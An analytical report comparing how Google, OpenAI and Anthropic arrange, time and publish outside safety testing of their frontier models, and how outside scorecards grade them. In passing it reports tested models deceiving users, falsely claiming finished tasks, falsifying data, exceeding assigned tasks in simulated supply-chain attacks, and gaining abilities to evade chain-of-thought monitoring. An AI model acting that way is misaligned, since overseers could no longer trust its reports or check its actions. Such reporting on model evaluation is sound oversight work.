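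*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post by annawang (2026) on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more demanding rule. A company would file a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) of each covered model with an auditor. It could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, with exceptions for emergencies. The company could keep training the model in the meantime, so the rule would slow research less than a full pause would.

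### Limited and general release

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, initially for a vetted group of cyber defenders. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described the model as "rolling out soon". On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The question is whether the testing preceded both dates or only the second.

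After giving defenders the model, Google withheld wider access until it had done further safety and performance testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). The safety report is dated October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's post about the model's safety, came out on the day of the wide release. Neither date is evidence that the outside tests were over when the defenders got the model.

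Most of the outside testing probably started before 30 September. Google's report covers outside tests of weapons, cyber and manipulation risks, which would be difficult to complete and write up in the eight full working days between the two releases. It is unclear whether these tests finished before the limited release.

The British lawmakers proposed counting a model as deployed when the public can use it. By that definition, Google had until 13 October to finish testing. That is a reasonable standard for most risks, because a small group of vetted defenders is unlikely to misuse a model, and their use may reveal problems before millions of people have it. A limited release is a weaker excuse for unfinished tests of loss of control, since a model can misbehave in a defender's network just as it can anywhere else.

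OpenAI also releases its models in stages. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. OpenAI then began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes access for a limited set of organisations that day and for paying users over the following days.

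The order of events is clearer for Astra than for Argon. OpenAI's system card for Astra has the same date as the limited release and includes sections on tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research, so those tests had almost certainly finished before the first customers got the model. It is unclear from the card whether they came before OpenAI's own staff used Astra widely.

Google gave its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a small group of cyber defenders on 28 October, about two weeks after Argon's general release, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026). Outside testers would have had to start by 30 September, the day Google announced Argon, to have 20 business days with Carbon before the defenders got it. They may have, but any organisation that tests both models would have been working on them at the same time.

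### Whether testers saw the version that customers got

A long test is less useful if the company changes the model afterwards. The Institute asked companies whether the version they released was the one that went through their final round of safety evaluations. Anthropic said it was. Google said it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it and had not mentioned them in the model card. The Institute printed Google's comment in OpenAI's column too, evidently by mistake, so OpenAI's answer is missing.

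Google deserves some credit for admitting this, but it chose the wrong answer. It ticked the box for companies that had described all further changes in the documentation, although its own comment shows that it had not described them for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google justifies this by saying that its longer reports include such details and that it considers Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship. The changes may well have been harmless, but even light fine-tuning can affect how readily a model refuses requests, and outsiders can't judge whether it did without a description.

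Anthropic's answer covers its own final evaluations, but not necessarily those by outside testers. UK AISI tested pre-release checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.7 and an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic partly addressed this by trying to reproduce the outside testers' initial findings on both the early and final versions. This gives some assurance that Anthropic didn't lose track of a problem UK AISI had found when the model changed, but it can't reveal new problems that only an outsider would have noticed.

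OpenAI gave testers of GPT-5.5 both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. An account that appears to be SecureBio's own reports scores for "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" rather than the released model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without safeguards. This is the closest match between tested and released versions that any of the three companies has documented.

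The most serious known mismatch concerns GPT-5.5's safeguards. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But UK AISI couldn't properly test that version before the release. A few more days might have been enough, given how quickly it broke the earlier version.

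## Who publishes the findings

Outside testers usually need the company's agreement to publish anything from the period before release, though UK AISI's trouble in testing GPT-5.5's safeguards did become public. Google says it writes the public summaries of its outside tests and has the final say on what goes in them. OpenAI and Anthropic also write summaries, but they let testers publish their own reports once the company has reviewed them.

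### From the tester's notes to the public

Suppose a tester puts an unreleased model through ten scenarios in which it could gain something by lying to its user, and runs each one 100 times. The model lies 30 times in one scenario and never in the other nine.

The tester can't freely publish this result, because it signed a confidentiality agreement before it got access. It sends a report to the company, whose staff compare the result with their own. According to Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, its staff checked whether the outside testers' findings agreed with internal tests, and considered those findings when deciding whether the model had reached a danger threshold.

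The company then drafts a passage for its system card or safety report. It could write that the model lied in 30% of runs in one scenario, that it lied in 3% of all runs, or that it was deceptive in limited circumstances. All three are accurate, but the first would worry most readers far more than the others. The company could also leave the result out because it doesn't affect any threshold.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows its draft to the tester before release so that the tester can confirm the facts. This should catch a wrong number, but it probably wouldn't stop a company from reporting 3% instead of 30% when both are correct. Google did not mention any such check in its survey answer.

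A tester that thinks the summary is too favorable can try to publish its own report. The company will usually want to read it first and may cut parts of it. In Europe, the tester's report may also go to the AI Office, but the public has no right to see it there.

### What the companies allow

The Institute's survey listed six publication arrangements, and companies could choose several. OpenAI chose five for GPT-5.5, Anthropic two for Claude Opus 4.7, and Google one for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

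| Arrangement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company writes its own summary | In some cases | Yes | Yes |
| Company publishes parts of the tester's report | Yes, as agreed excerpts | Not chosen | Not chosen |
| Tester publishes after company review | Yes | Yes | Not chosen |
| Tester publishes without approval | Only for tests of the released model | Not chosen | Not chosen |
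| Findings stay private | If the tester prefers | Not chosen | Not chosen |
| Final say on the company's own document | OpenAI | Not stated | Google |

OpenAI's five choices make it look more liberal than it is. Testers can publish without approval only if they test the model after its release, and anyone with access to GPT-5.5 or Gemini can do much the same. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that results from before the release are confidential and that testers need its approval to publish them. For those results, OpenAI's rule is close to Anthropic's and possibly stricter, since OpenAI can block a report by withholding approval, while Anthropic mentioned review and possible redaction.

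Google, by contrast, said that it publishes high-level summaries, "appropriate for the risks being evaluated", in its model cards and technical reports. It did not choose the option that would let testers publish after review. Its answer describes what happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it doesn't prove that Google would refuse a tester who asked to publish. But if Google allowed testers to publish, it would probably have said so.

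OpenAI and Anthropic apparently still have considerable control over what testers publish. METR writes at the top of its GPT-5 report that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR adds that no other report on its website needed a company's approval.

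Lawyers have an obvious reason to check a report for trade secrets, but communications staff protect the company's reputation, so their involvement is harder to justify. There is no evidence that they weakened METR's conclusions. METR helped its readers by disclosing the arrangement, whereas readers of a company's own summary have no similar way to judge what the company left out.

Of the three companies' programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws in AI systems, Google's is the most open about publication. According to the Future of Life Institute, a researcher in Google's programme decides when to disclose a flaw, though Google expects advance notice and may withhold the reward if the disclosure puts users in immediate danger. OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's private programme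 also sign one, and may disclose only that the programme exists and that they take part. Google's rule covers products already in use, but it shows that the company can tolerate outsiders publishing on their own schedule.

### What readers learn about comparable models

The clearest comparison concerns deception. According to Google's Gemini 3 Pro report, testers examined whether the model would deceive a user or developer about what it had done, and found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google doesn't describe the circumstances or say how often the deception occurred.

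Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for something very similar, and OpenAI published how often that model and its predecessor falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task. Apollo may well have run the Gemini 3 Pro tests too, since Google has named it as a tester of Gemini 3 and it specialises in testing for deception. If so, the companies, not the tester, account for the difference in what readers learn.

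Google's experts also conclude from the finding on Gemini 3 Pro that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour in real tasks, but that severe harm is very unlikely because the model is poor at acting stealthily and at understanding its own situation. The argument is reasonable, and Google publishes the stealth and awareness test scores that support it. But readers can't weigh it against the outside testers' result, because they don't know how often the model deceived people in the relevant runs.

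Google reports the rest of the outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro in a similar way. The only figure is a count of about 75,000 prompts in the manipulation test, and the only grade is "moderate", for the risk of radiological and nuclear misuse. Google says the outsiders' results on weapons, cyber and AI research were consistent with its own, but nobody else can check this without the outside scores. It mentions that the outsiders used a similar earlier version of the model, but no other limits on their work, such as short deadlines or tests they couldn't finish.

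Google discloses much more about its own tests. In the same report, it states that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges and none of 13 newer ones that simulate complete attacks, and that 610 people took part in the manipulation study. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed on chemical and biological tests, including Google's on the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google knows how to report a test properly, so its vagueness about outside tests is probably a choice.

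UK AISI's section in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra shows what a fuller account looks like. The institute wanted to know whether people could still oversee the model by reading its chain of thought, and it reported four results:

- Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems with a "time horizon" of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is a measure of difficulty, based on the problems a model gets right half the time.
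- When told to shape its reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.
- Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's, and more often contained phrases with no clear meaning.
- The summaries of Astra's reasoning that users receive were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks.

UK AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It said it had little time, hadn't tested whether Astra actually evades monitors, and hadn't finished its tests on longer tasks with tools. It also warned that the mathematics result might be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

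Readers can check these figures against OpenAI's own. OpenAI found that Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time when the reasoning was of medium length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. UK AISI's percentages are higher, perhaps because it included more short passages of reasoning, which are easier to control, but both found a large increase from Sol to Astra. Google's assurance that outside and internal results agree would be more convincing if readers could compare them in the same way.

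OpenAI also published less flattering results in the Astra card. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, UK AISI found that the model went beyond its assigned task in a minority of cases even after being told its limits, and that some of these cases involved simulated attacks on the software supply chain. Apollo Research's results were mixed, and included a finding that Astra falsified data much less than Sol did.

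Anthropic publishes a similar amount of detail in places, but its summary can mislead. In the summary for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment", meaning Anthropic's own judgement that the model poses little risk in automated AI research. But METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, a caveat that appears later in the same card, so its agreement is weaker support than the summary suggests. Anthropic deserves credit for printing METR's caveats, but most readers will probably see only the summary.

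Readers also benefit when a company keeps a tester's wording. jc-aiwiki, a private wiki, quotes METR's finding from Anthropic's earlier card that Mythos 5 was "likely unable to fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects lasting several weeks. METR reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, although that model did far better on one of METR's tasks. Readers can therefore ask how much a model would have to improve before METR changed its conclusion.

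The Google report on Gemini 4 Argon is the one to compare with these two cards, since all three came out in September or October 2026. Its chapters on weapons, cyber and manipulation cover outside testing near the end, after Google's own assessment. In the manipulation chapter, Google's assessment takes up about 11 pages and the outside testing about one. A page is enough for the kind of account UK AISI gave of Astra, but it is not established whether Google used it for scores and limitations.

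| What readers can see of the outside tests | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-6 Astra (UK AISI's tests) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR's tests) | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results as numbers | One grade, no rates | Yes, beside the previous model's | Partly | Not established |
| Methods | A few sentences for each risk | A description of each test | Tasks, time and sources | Not established |
| Adverse findings | Yes, without rates | Yes, with rates | Yes, on the training contest | Not established |
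| Limits of the testing | Earlier version of the model | Several, from UK AISI | Several, from METR | Not established |
| Whose account it is | Google's | UK AISI's, as printed by OpenAI | METR's, as printed by Anthropic | Not established |

The table is a little unfair to Google because its Gemini 3 Pro report is ten months older than the other two companies' cards. But Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with no new account of outside tests, while OpenAI published Apollo's and Irregular's scores for GPT-5.5 that April.

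### Reports by the testers themselves

Several outside testers have published their own accounts of models they examined before release:

- **o1:** The American and British institutes published a joint report with their methods, scores and difficulties.
- **GPT-5:** METR published a full report, after OpenAI's approval.
- **GPT-5.5:** SecureBio appears to have published its own scores for a checkpoint.
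- **GPT-5.6 Sol:** METR published its estimates of the length of task the model could complete.

All four are about OpenAI's models. When the Future of Life Institute asked about publication, OpenAI pointed to METR, UK AISI and SecureBio as testers that had written about their work before release.

A tester's own report can preserve uncertainty that a company might leave out. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three very different estimates and trusted none of them. A company summarizing the results in one paragraph might be tempted to report only one estimate, and could defend any of the three.

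Anthropic's rules also allow testers to publish, and METR's account of Mythos 5.1 is in Anthropic's card. Other information comes out in the press. According to Ticong, Anthropic acknowledged that failures in its controls and in the model's behaviour contributed to an incident during security testing of Claude. UK AISI said that the test setup did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic's separate review of the institute's transcripts was still pending, so the public had only two short statements.

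Neither Google's survey answer nor its Gemini 3 Pro report mentions a tester's own report on a Gemini model tested before release. Testers may have published one without Google drawing attention to it, but Google's choice to summarise the findings itself would explain why none is well known. Apollo Research and METR have both written publicly about other companies' models.

Outsiders have also published critical work on Google's safety claims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined Google's argument that its models are unable to scheme. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The reviewers raised new concerns that they believe materially affect how far the argument applies and whether anyone should base decisions on it. Google made this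 valuable scrutiny possible by publishing its reasoning, but the reviewers were assessing an argument, not testing a new model before its release.

Government institutes publish selectively. OpenAI says some testers prefer to keep their full findings private, and cites some of the testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) as examples. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is its first public analysis of trends in the evaluations it has run since November 2023. The report is useful for judging how fast AI is improving, but a customer choosing between Gemini and Claude needs reports on those two models.

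Sometimes a company reports on a government's testing. OpenAI has described how CAISI's specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. OpenAI called this a preliminary step. Such an account is better than none, but OpenAI has an interest in presenting the examination of its own product as a successful partnership.

### How long readers wait

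OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish their accounts of outside testing on the day they release a model. Google has often taken longer. The table shows the number of days from the first release to customers or the public, including limited releases.

| Model | First release | First account of its outside tests | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | System card | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | System card, same date | 0 |
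| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | System card | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Revised model card, 28 April 2025 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework report, November 2025 | 12 at most |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Google's survey answer, summer 2026 | More than 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Safety report, October 2026 | Probably 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | No model card listed by 23 November 2026 | At least 26, unless a report appeared elsewhere |

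The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are based on the assumption that the companies released the card with the model, as they usually do. The 13 days for Argon are based on the assumption that Google published the report on the day of the general release, alongside Dragan and Popa's post about the model's safety. The delay from that release is probably zero. Vetted cyber defenders had Argon during those 13 days, whereas OpenAI published Astra's card before its wider release, when only a limited set of organisations had the model.

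Google has shortened its publication delay for its main flagships from 34 days to at most 12, and then to none for most users of Argon. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception because of Google's reporting policy. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the company publishes one detailed technical report for each model family, and that the next was due only after the 2.5 series became generally available. A spokesperson told Fortune the same.

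Under the rule, Google can let the public use a preview for months before the full report is due, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose longer report came in late June. A later model in the same family may never get a full report. Readers of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card have to go back to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, which can't contain test results for a model released three months later.

Google evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro again and told the Institute that outsiders had tested it for all four main risks, so it had new outside findings to publish. A page or two would have been enough. Google says it conducts a further risk assessment of a later version only if the model has meaningful new abilities or is materially better. That's fair for small updates, because a long report on each one would take effort and mostly repeat the previous report.

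OpenAI avoids the problem by covering related models in an existing document, where readers can find the new material. On 22 September 2026, it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card. It has also published late at times, as with the Deep Research card, and it published no safety report for GPT-4.1.

A document published promptly can also contain errors. OpenAI lists changes at the top of the Astra card. Six days after release, it added a clearer warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and it later corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. Anthropic also lists corrections to its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including one to its description of a grading change it had not yet made. Google's addition of outside testers to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, by contrast, is known largely because PauseAI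 recorded it. The May 2025 version of that card gives the date of the latest update and includes a notice that Google may revise it from time to time.

### Reasons for secrecy

The best reason to withhold a finding is that it would help someone do harm. A report that explains which questions got useful answers about a pathogen is partly a guide to using the model, and a working jailbreak is dangerous until the company has blocked it. But companies can publish a result without the method. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.5 had beaten every human expert score on SecureBio's written questions, which would give little help to someone planning an attack. The public also knows that UK AISI took six hours to find its universal jailbreak, but not how the jailbreak works. The Future of Life Institute warns that companies may cite dangerous information to limit what they disclose, especially about biology,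 and outsiders can't easily tell when that reason is genuine.

Trade secrets are another legitimate concern. METR could assess Mythos 5.1 partly because Anthropic shared inside information, which few companies would give to a tester who could publish it at will. Some confidentiality therefore helps testers get deeper access. This argument is weaker for Google, which reported giving testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro no inside information about the model. Testers who only send prompts and read the answers learn few secrets. Google seems to offer less generous terms on both access and publication.

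Testers have their own secrets to protect, such as UK AISI's private hacking challenges, and governments may have classified reasons not to publish. Neither is a reason to withhold scores, as UK AISI's section on Astra shows.

A company might also argue that early findings are unreliable. Testers with two weeks and an unfinished checkpoint will make mistakes, and a wrong number can spread widely before anyone corrects it. After the Gemini 3 release, a commenter on thezvi proposed a sensible compromise in which known testers could confirm the basic facts in the company's account on release day, say that they had no overwhelming objection, and publish careful reports later. Google could do this with little trouble, though its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro would have had to name the testers.

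Google has also held back some safety findings for a separate audit, according to Dataconomy. An audit can be a good substitute for publication if a competent outsider sees everything and reports whether the company's claims are accurate. But Dataconomy doesn't say who carries out Google's audit or whether anyone will publish its conclusions. Without that information, the audit doesn't address the criticism from Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who said that the sparse report on Gemini 2.5 Pro made it impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public safety commitments.

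Companies rarely mention the commercial reason for publishing less, which is that disclosing more gives critics more to quote. Each company therefore has an incentive to be slightly vaguer than its rivals. After OpenAI published UK AISI's and Apollo's findings on Astra, Futurum Group's analysts could write that the outside testing "adds texture rather than reassurance". Nobody could criticize Gemini 3 Pro as specifically, because Google published no rates.

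Laws could remove that incentive by requiring the same disclosure from every company, but the current ones don't go far enough. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require companies to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, which they can do without publishing any outside results.

The Illinois law's audit requirement is more demanding. From 2028, large developers must give an outside auditor unredacted versions of everything they publish under the law, and the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must post a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor doesn't have to test the model, so the law alone wouldn't make public what Apollo or UK AISI found. The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies, including these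 three, and recorded none as already having independent experts verify its internal safety tests.

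## How outside scorecards rank the three companies

Neither of the two main outside scorecards puts Google ahead on outside testing. In its latest index, the Future of Life Institute gives Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same grade for assessing risks but describes OpenAI as the leader. A team from Stanford and other universities gives Google zero out of three points for disclosing outside evaluation, and OpenAI and Anthropic one each. Both results are weaker evidence than they look, because outside testing makes up only about 3% of either scorecard.

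### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute chooses the companies and indicators and gathers the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts gives the grades. Most of the panellists are academics, such as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Another panellist, David Krueger, was a founding research director at UK AISI, so he has first-hand knowledge of government testing. The panellists read a sheet of facts about each company and graded it against a fixed scale, rather than simply ranking the companies against each other.

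Outside testing belongs to the domain called risk assessment, which has six indicators:

- tests for dangerous abilities;
- elicitation, meaning how well the company brings out a model's full ability in those tests;
- human uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model's help;
- independent review of the company's own tests;
- outside testing before release;
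- bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws.

Reviewers give each domain a single grade and can weight its indicators as they like. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. For example, a B (3.0), a C+ (2.3) and a C (2.0) average 2.43, which is a C+. The overall grade is the average of the six domain scores. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, outside testing would determine one thirty-sixth of the overall grade.

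The table shows the risk-assessment grades from the last three editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The two earlier editions are *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025*.

| Edition | Evidence up to | Panel | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 6 | C+ | C | C- |
| Winter 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 8 | B | B | C+ |
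| Summer 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 7 | C+ | C+ | C+ |

Google caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 because their grades fell while its own stayed the same. The Institute appears to round scores down, since Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 earned a C+ although a B- starts at 2.7. If it rounds domain scores the same way, Anthropic and OpenAI each lost more than 0.3 points between the last two editions.

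It is hard to tell why Anthropic's grade fell. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and two panellists left and one joined between the two editions. The 2026 survey also asked companies for more detail about their financial and governance ties to testers, which gave reviewers new grounds for criticism. The lack of uplift trials doesn't explain the fall, because the Institute had already noted that gap in the Winter edition, when Anthropic got a B.

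Google's unchanged C+ is just as puzzling. Between the two editions, its entry went from naming no outside testers to naming three, and the company published a much longer report on Gemini 3 Pro. Either the panel became stricter or outside testing had little influence on the grade.

Companies with the same grade therefore didn't necessarily do equally well on outside testing. Suppose a reviewer marks each indicator separately and weights all six equally. A company with a B+ (3.3) for outside testing and an average of 2.1 on the other five indicators scores 2.3, a C+. So does a company with a D+ (1.3) for outside testing and an average of 2.5 on the others. Google could plausibly have offset a lower mark for outside testing with higher marks on other indicators. It ran a human study of harmful manipulation, while the Institute's sheet lists no manipulation tests for GPT-5.5. Google also lets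 almost anyone join its bug bounty, whereas OpenAI chose participants for its GPT-5.5 bounty by invitation or application, and Anthropic's programme is private.

The written comments are more useful than the letter grades. In summer 2025 the Institute advised Google to be more open about outside evaluations of dangerous abilities and to invest more in them, and credited OpenAI with sharing more detail. That winter, it urged Google not to select and pay its own outside evaluators. In 2026 it recommended that Google get an independent audit but no longer mentioned outside testers. The reviewers may have seen an improvement, or they may only have had more urgent advice to give.

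In the 2026 edition, the Institute says OpenAI leads in risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its "diverse engagement with external testing". It places Google slightly behind for the detail in its model cards. Reviewers wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", and that Google had no formal audit. Based on these comments, OpenAI ranks first on outside testing, but the order of the other two is unclear.

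### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The index has 100 items, each worth one point, on what a company discloses about its data, its models and how customers use them. It measures openness, so a company can earn a point on an item by disclosing that it does nothing in that area.

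*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, ranks Anthropic second and OpenAI fifth among the six companies scored in every edition. Meta was sixth, so Google finished between Anthropic and OpenAI. All three finished in the middle group. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers set stricter standards for several items. Google does worst of the three on outside testing, but it is not the least open overall.

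Three items concern outside evaluation. The scores are for Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, the models listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

| Item | What a company must disclose | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised access | Whether outsiders get early or deeper access, and roughly how many of each type | 0 | 0 | 0 |
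| Risk evaluation before release | Who tested the model, on what terms and for what payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| External risk evaluation | Statistics on all the parties contracted to evaluate risks | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three companies scored zero on the second item, but for different reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic named their testers but didn't disclose the terms of the work, while Google described its usual terms but didn't name anyone. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which contains Google's answers, the company says that it usually pays testers and lets them choose their own methods, and that they wrote their reports independently of Google DeepMind. Some worked on the tests full-time and others part-time. Afterwards they gave Google their prompts and the model's answers, and Google's staff rated the severity of each problem. Under the scoring rules, Google would have got a point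 if it had stated that no outsider had tested the model.

Google also told the Stanford team that a "government body", which it did not name, had tested the model. It said that external groups get access before a model is "generally available". UK AISI's late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro is consistent with that, because the model did not become generally available until June 2025.

The one point separating Google from OpenAI is debatable. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* awards it because OpenAI disclosed "two contracted parties", apparently the American and British government institutes. But the item requires statistics on all contracted parties, which OpenAI didn't provide. On the first of the three items, the same scorers denied OpenAI a point because they couldn't tell whether its list of organisations was complete. A stricter scorer could have given OpenAI zero on all three,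 the same score as Google. OpenAI's disclosure was still better, since a reader could at least contact the testers.

Anthropic's point is easier to justify. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Apollo Research, the consultancy Deloitte, the American and British institutes, the National Nuclear Security Administration (the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons), and Eleos AI Research, which studied whether the model might have welfare of its own. The Future of Life Institute found far fewer testers for later Claude models, so its tables may undercount Anthropic's testers.

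The researchers compiled Anthropic's report themselves because Anthropic didn't submit one, while Google and OpenAI prepared their own. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so this probably didn't help Anthropic's score. Kevin Klyman, one of the paper's lead researchers, started a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. A colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions, and Google's three zeros don't suggest favouritism.

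### Other comparisons

The Future of Life Institute lists several related projects, but they mostly compare things other than outside testing. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' published safety policies, and the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for a separate domain. A company with a strong policy on outside testing might earn credit there even if it had not yet carried out the policy. Zach Stein-Perlman runs two websites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, that assess how companies try to prevent catastrophes and what they claim about their models' safety. According to the Institute, both were last updated in September 2025, two months before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

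In the same month, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a comparison of the reports that companies submit under a voluntary G7 scheme. It covers how companies govern and manage risk in general. The list of test periods by miclchen is narrower than any of these projects but more useful for outside testing.

### How far to trust the scores

Both scorecards depend on what companies disclose. The Institute acknowledges it can't verify their claims and must assume official reports are truthful. It also says it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little may get the same grade as one that barely tests.

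Companies also have some freedom in how they answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) let a company confirm that outside organisations had tested its model without naming them. OpenAI instead named five organisations that had tested its models, including o3. Naming the testers is the better answer, but the panel's single grade for the domain doesn't show how much it affected the result.

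Leaving questions blank can hurt a company. The reviewers probably remarked on Anthropic's "minimal external footprint" partly because Anthropic skipped some questions and its sheet listed only one tester. The sheet may have omitted CAISI.

But leaving questions blank can also protect a company from criticism. The Institute criticised Google and OpenAI by name for paying their testers, which it knew because both had disclosed it. It also criticised OpenAI for finishing outside tests only after broad internal use, and called it the only company to disclose the timing, though the Institute's own evidence sheet also contains an answer from Meta. Anthropic answered neither question and avoided both criticisms, although the Institute complained in general about companies that disclosed too little. Penalising candid answers more than silence gives companies a reason to disclose less next time.

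The Institute compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two months later. Google told the Institute that Gemini 3.1 Pro was not a "new" flagship under its safety framework. By Google's reasoning, the fairer comparison is with Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older than GPT-5.5. The Institute partly allowed for this by adding facts from the Gemini 3 Pro report, including outside tests, to Google's column. This helped Google, because the panel would otherwise have had little except a short model card and Google's survey answers. The allowance is reasonable, but it means that Google's C+ covers two models combined.

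The Institute also campaigns on AI risk, so it is not a neutral observer of the industry. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether the company completed the Institute's own survey. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, so they can affect the overall grade but not the one for risk assessment. A panel that is harsh on the whole industry would also lower all three companies' grades, but this matters less in a comparison. Careless editing is a greater concern. The 2026 edition gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in the table and a C+ in the text beneath it, for the same score of 2.28.

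The main problem with both scorecards is now their age. Stanford's scores cover models from the first half of 2025, before Google had publicly named any testers, and Google has since partly changed the practice that earned it a zero for anonymity. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and both Gemini 4 models. Later events could raise Google's grade, because it gave the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, and lower Anthropic's, because it kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI.
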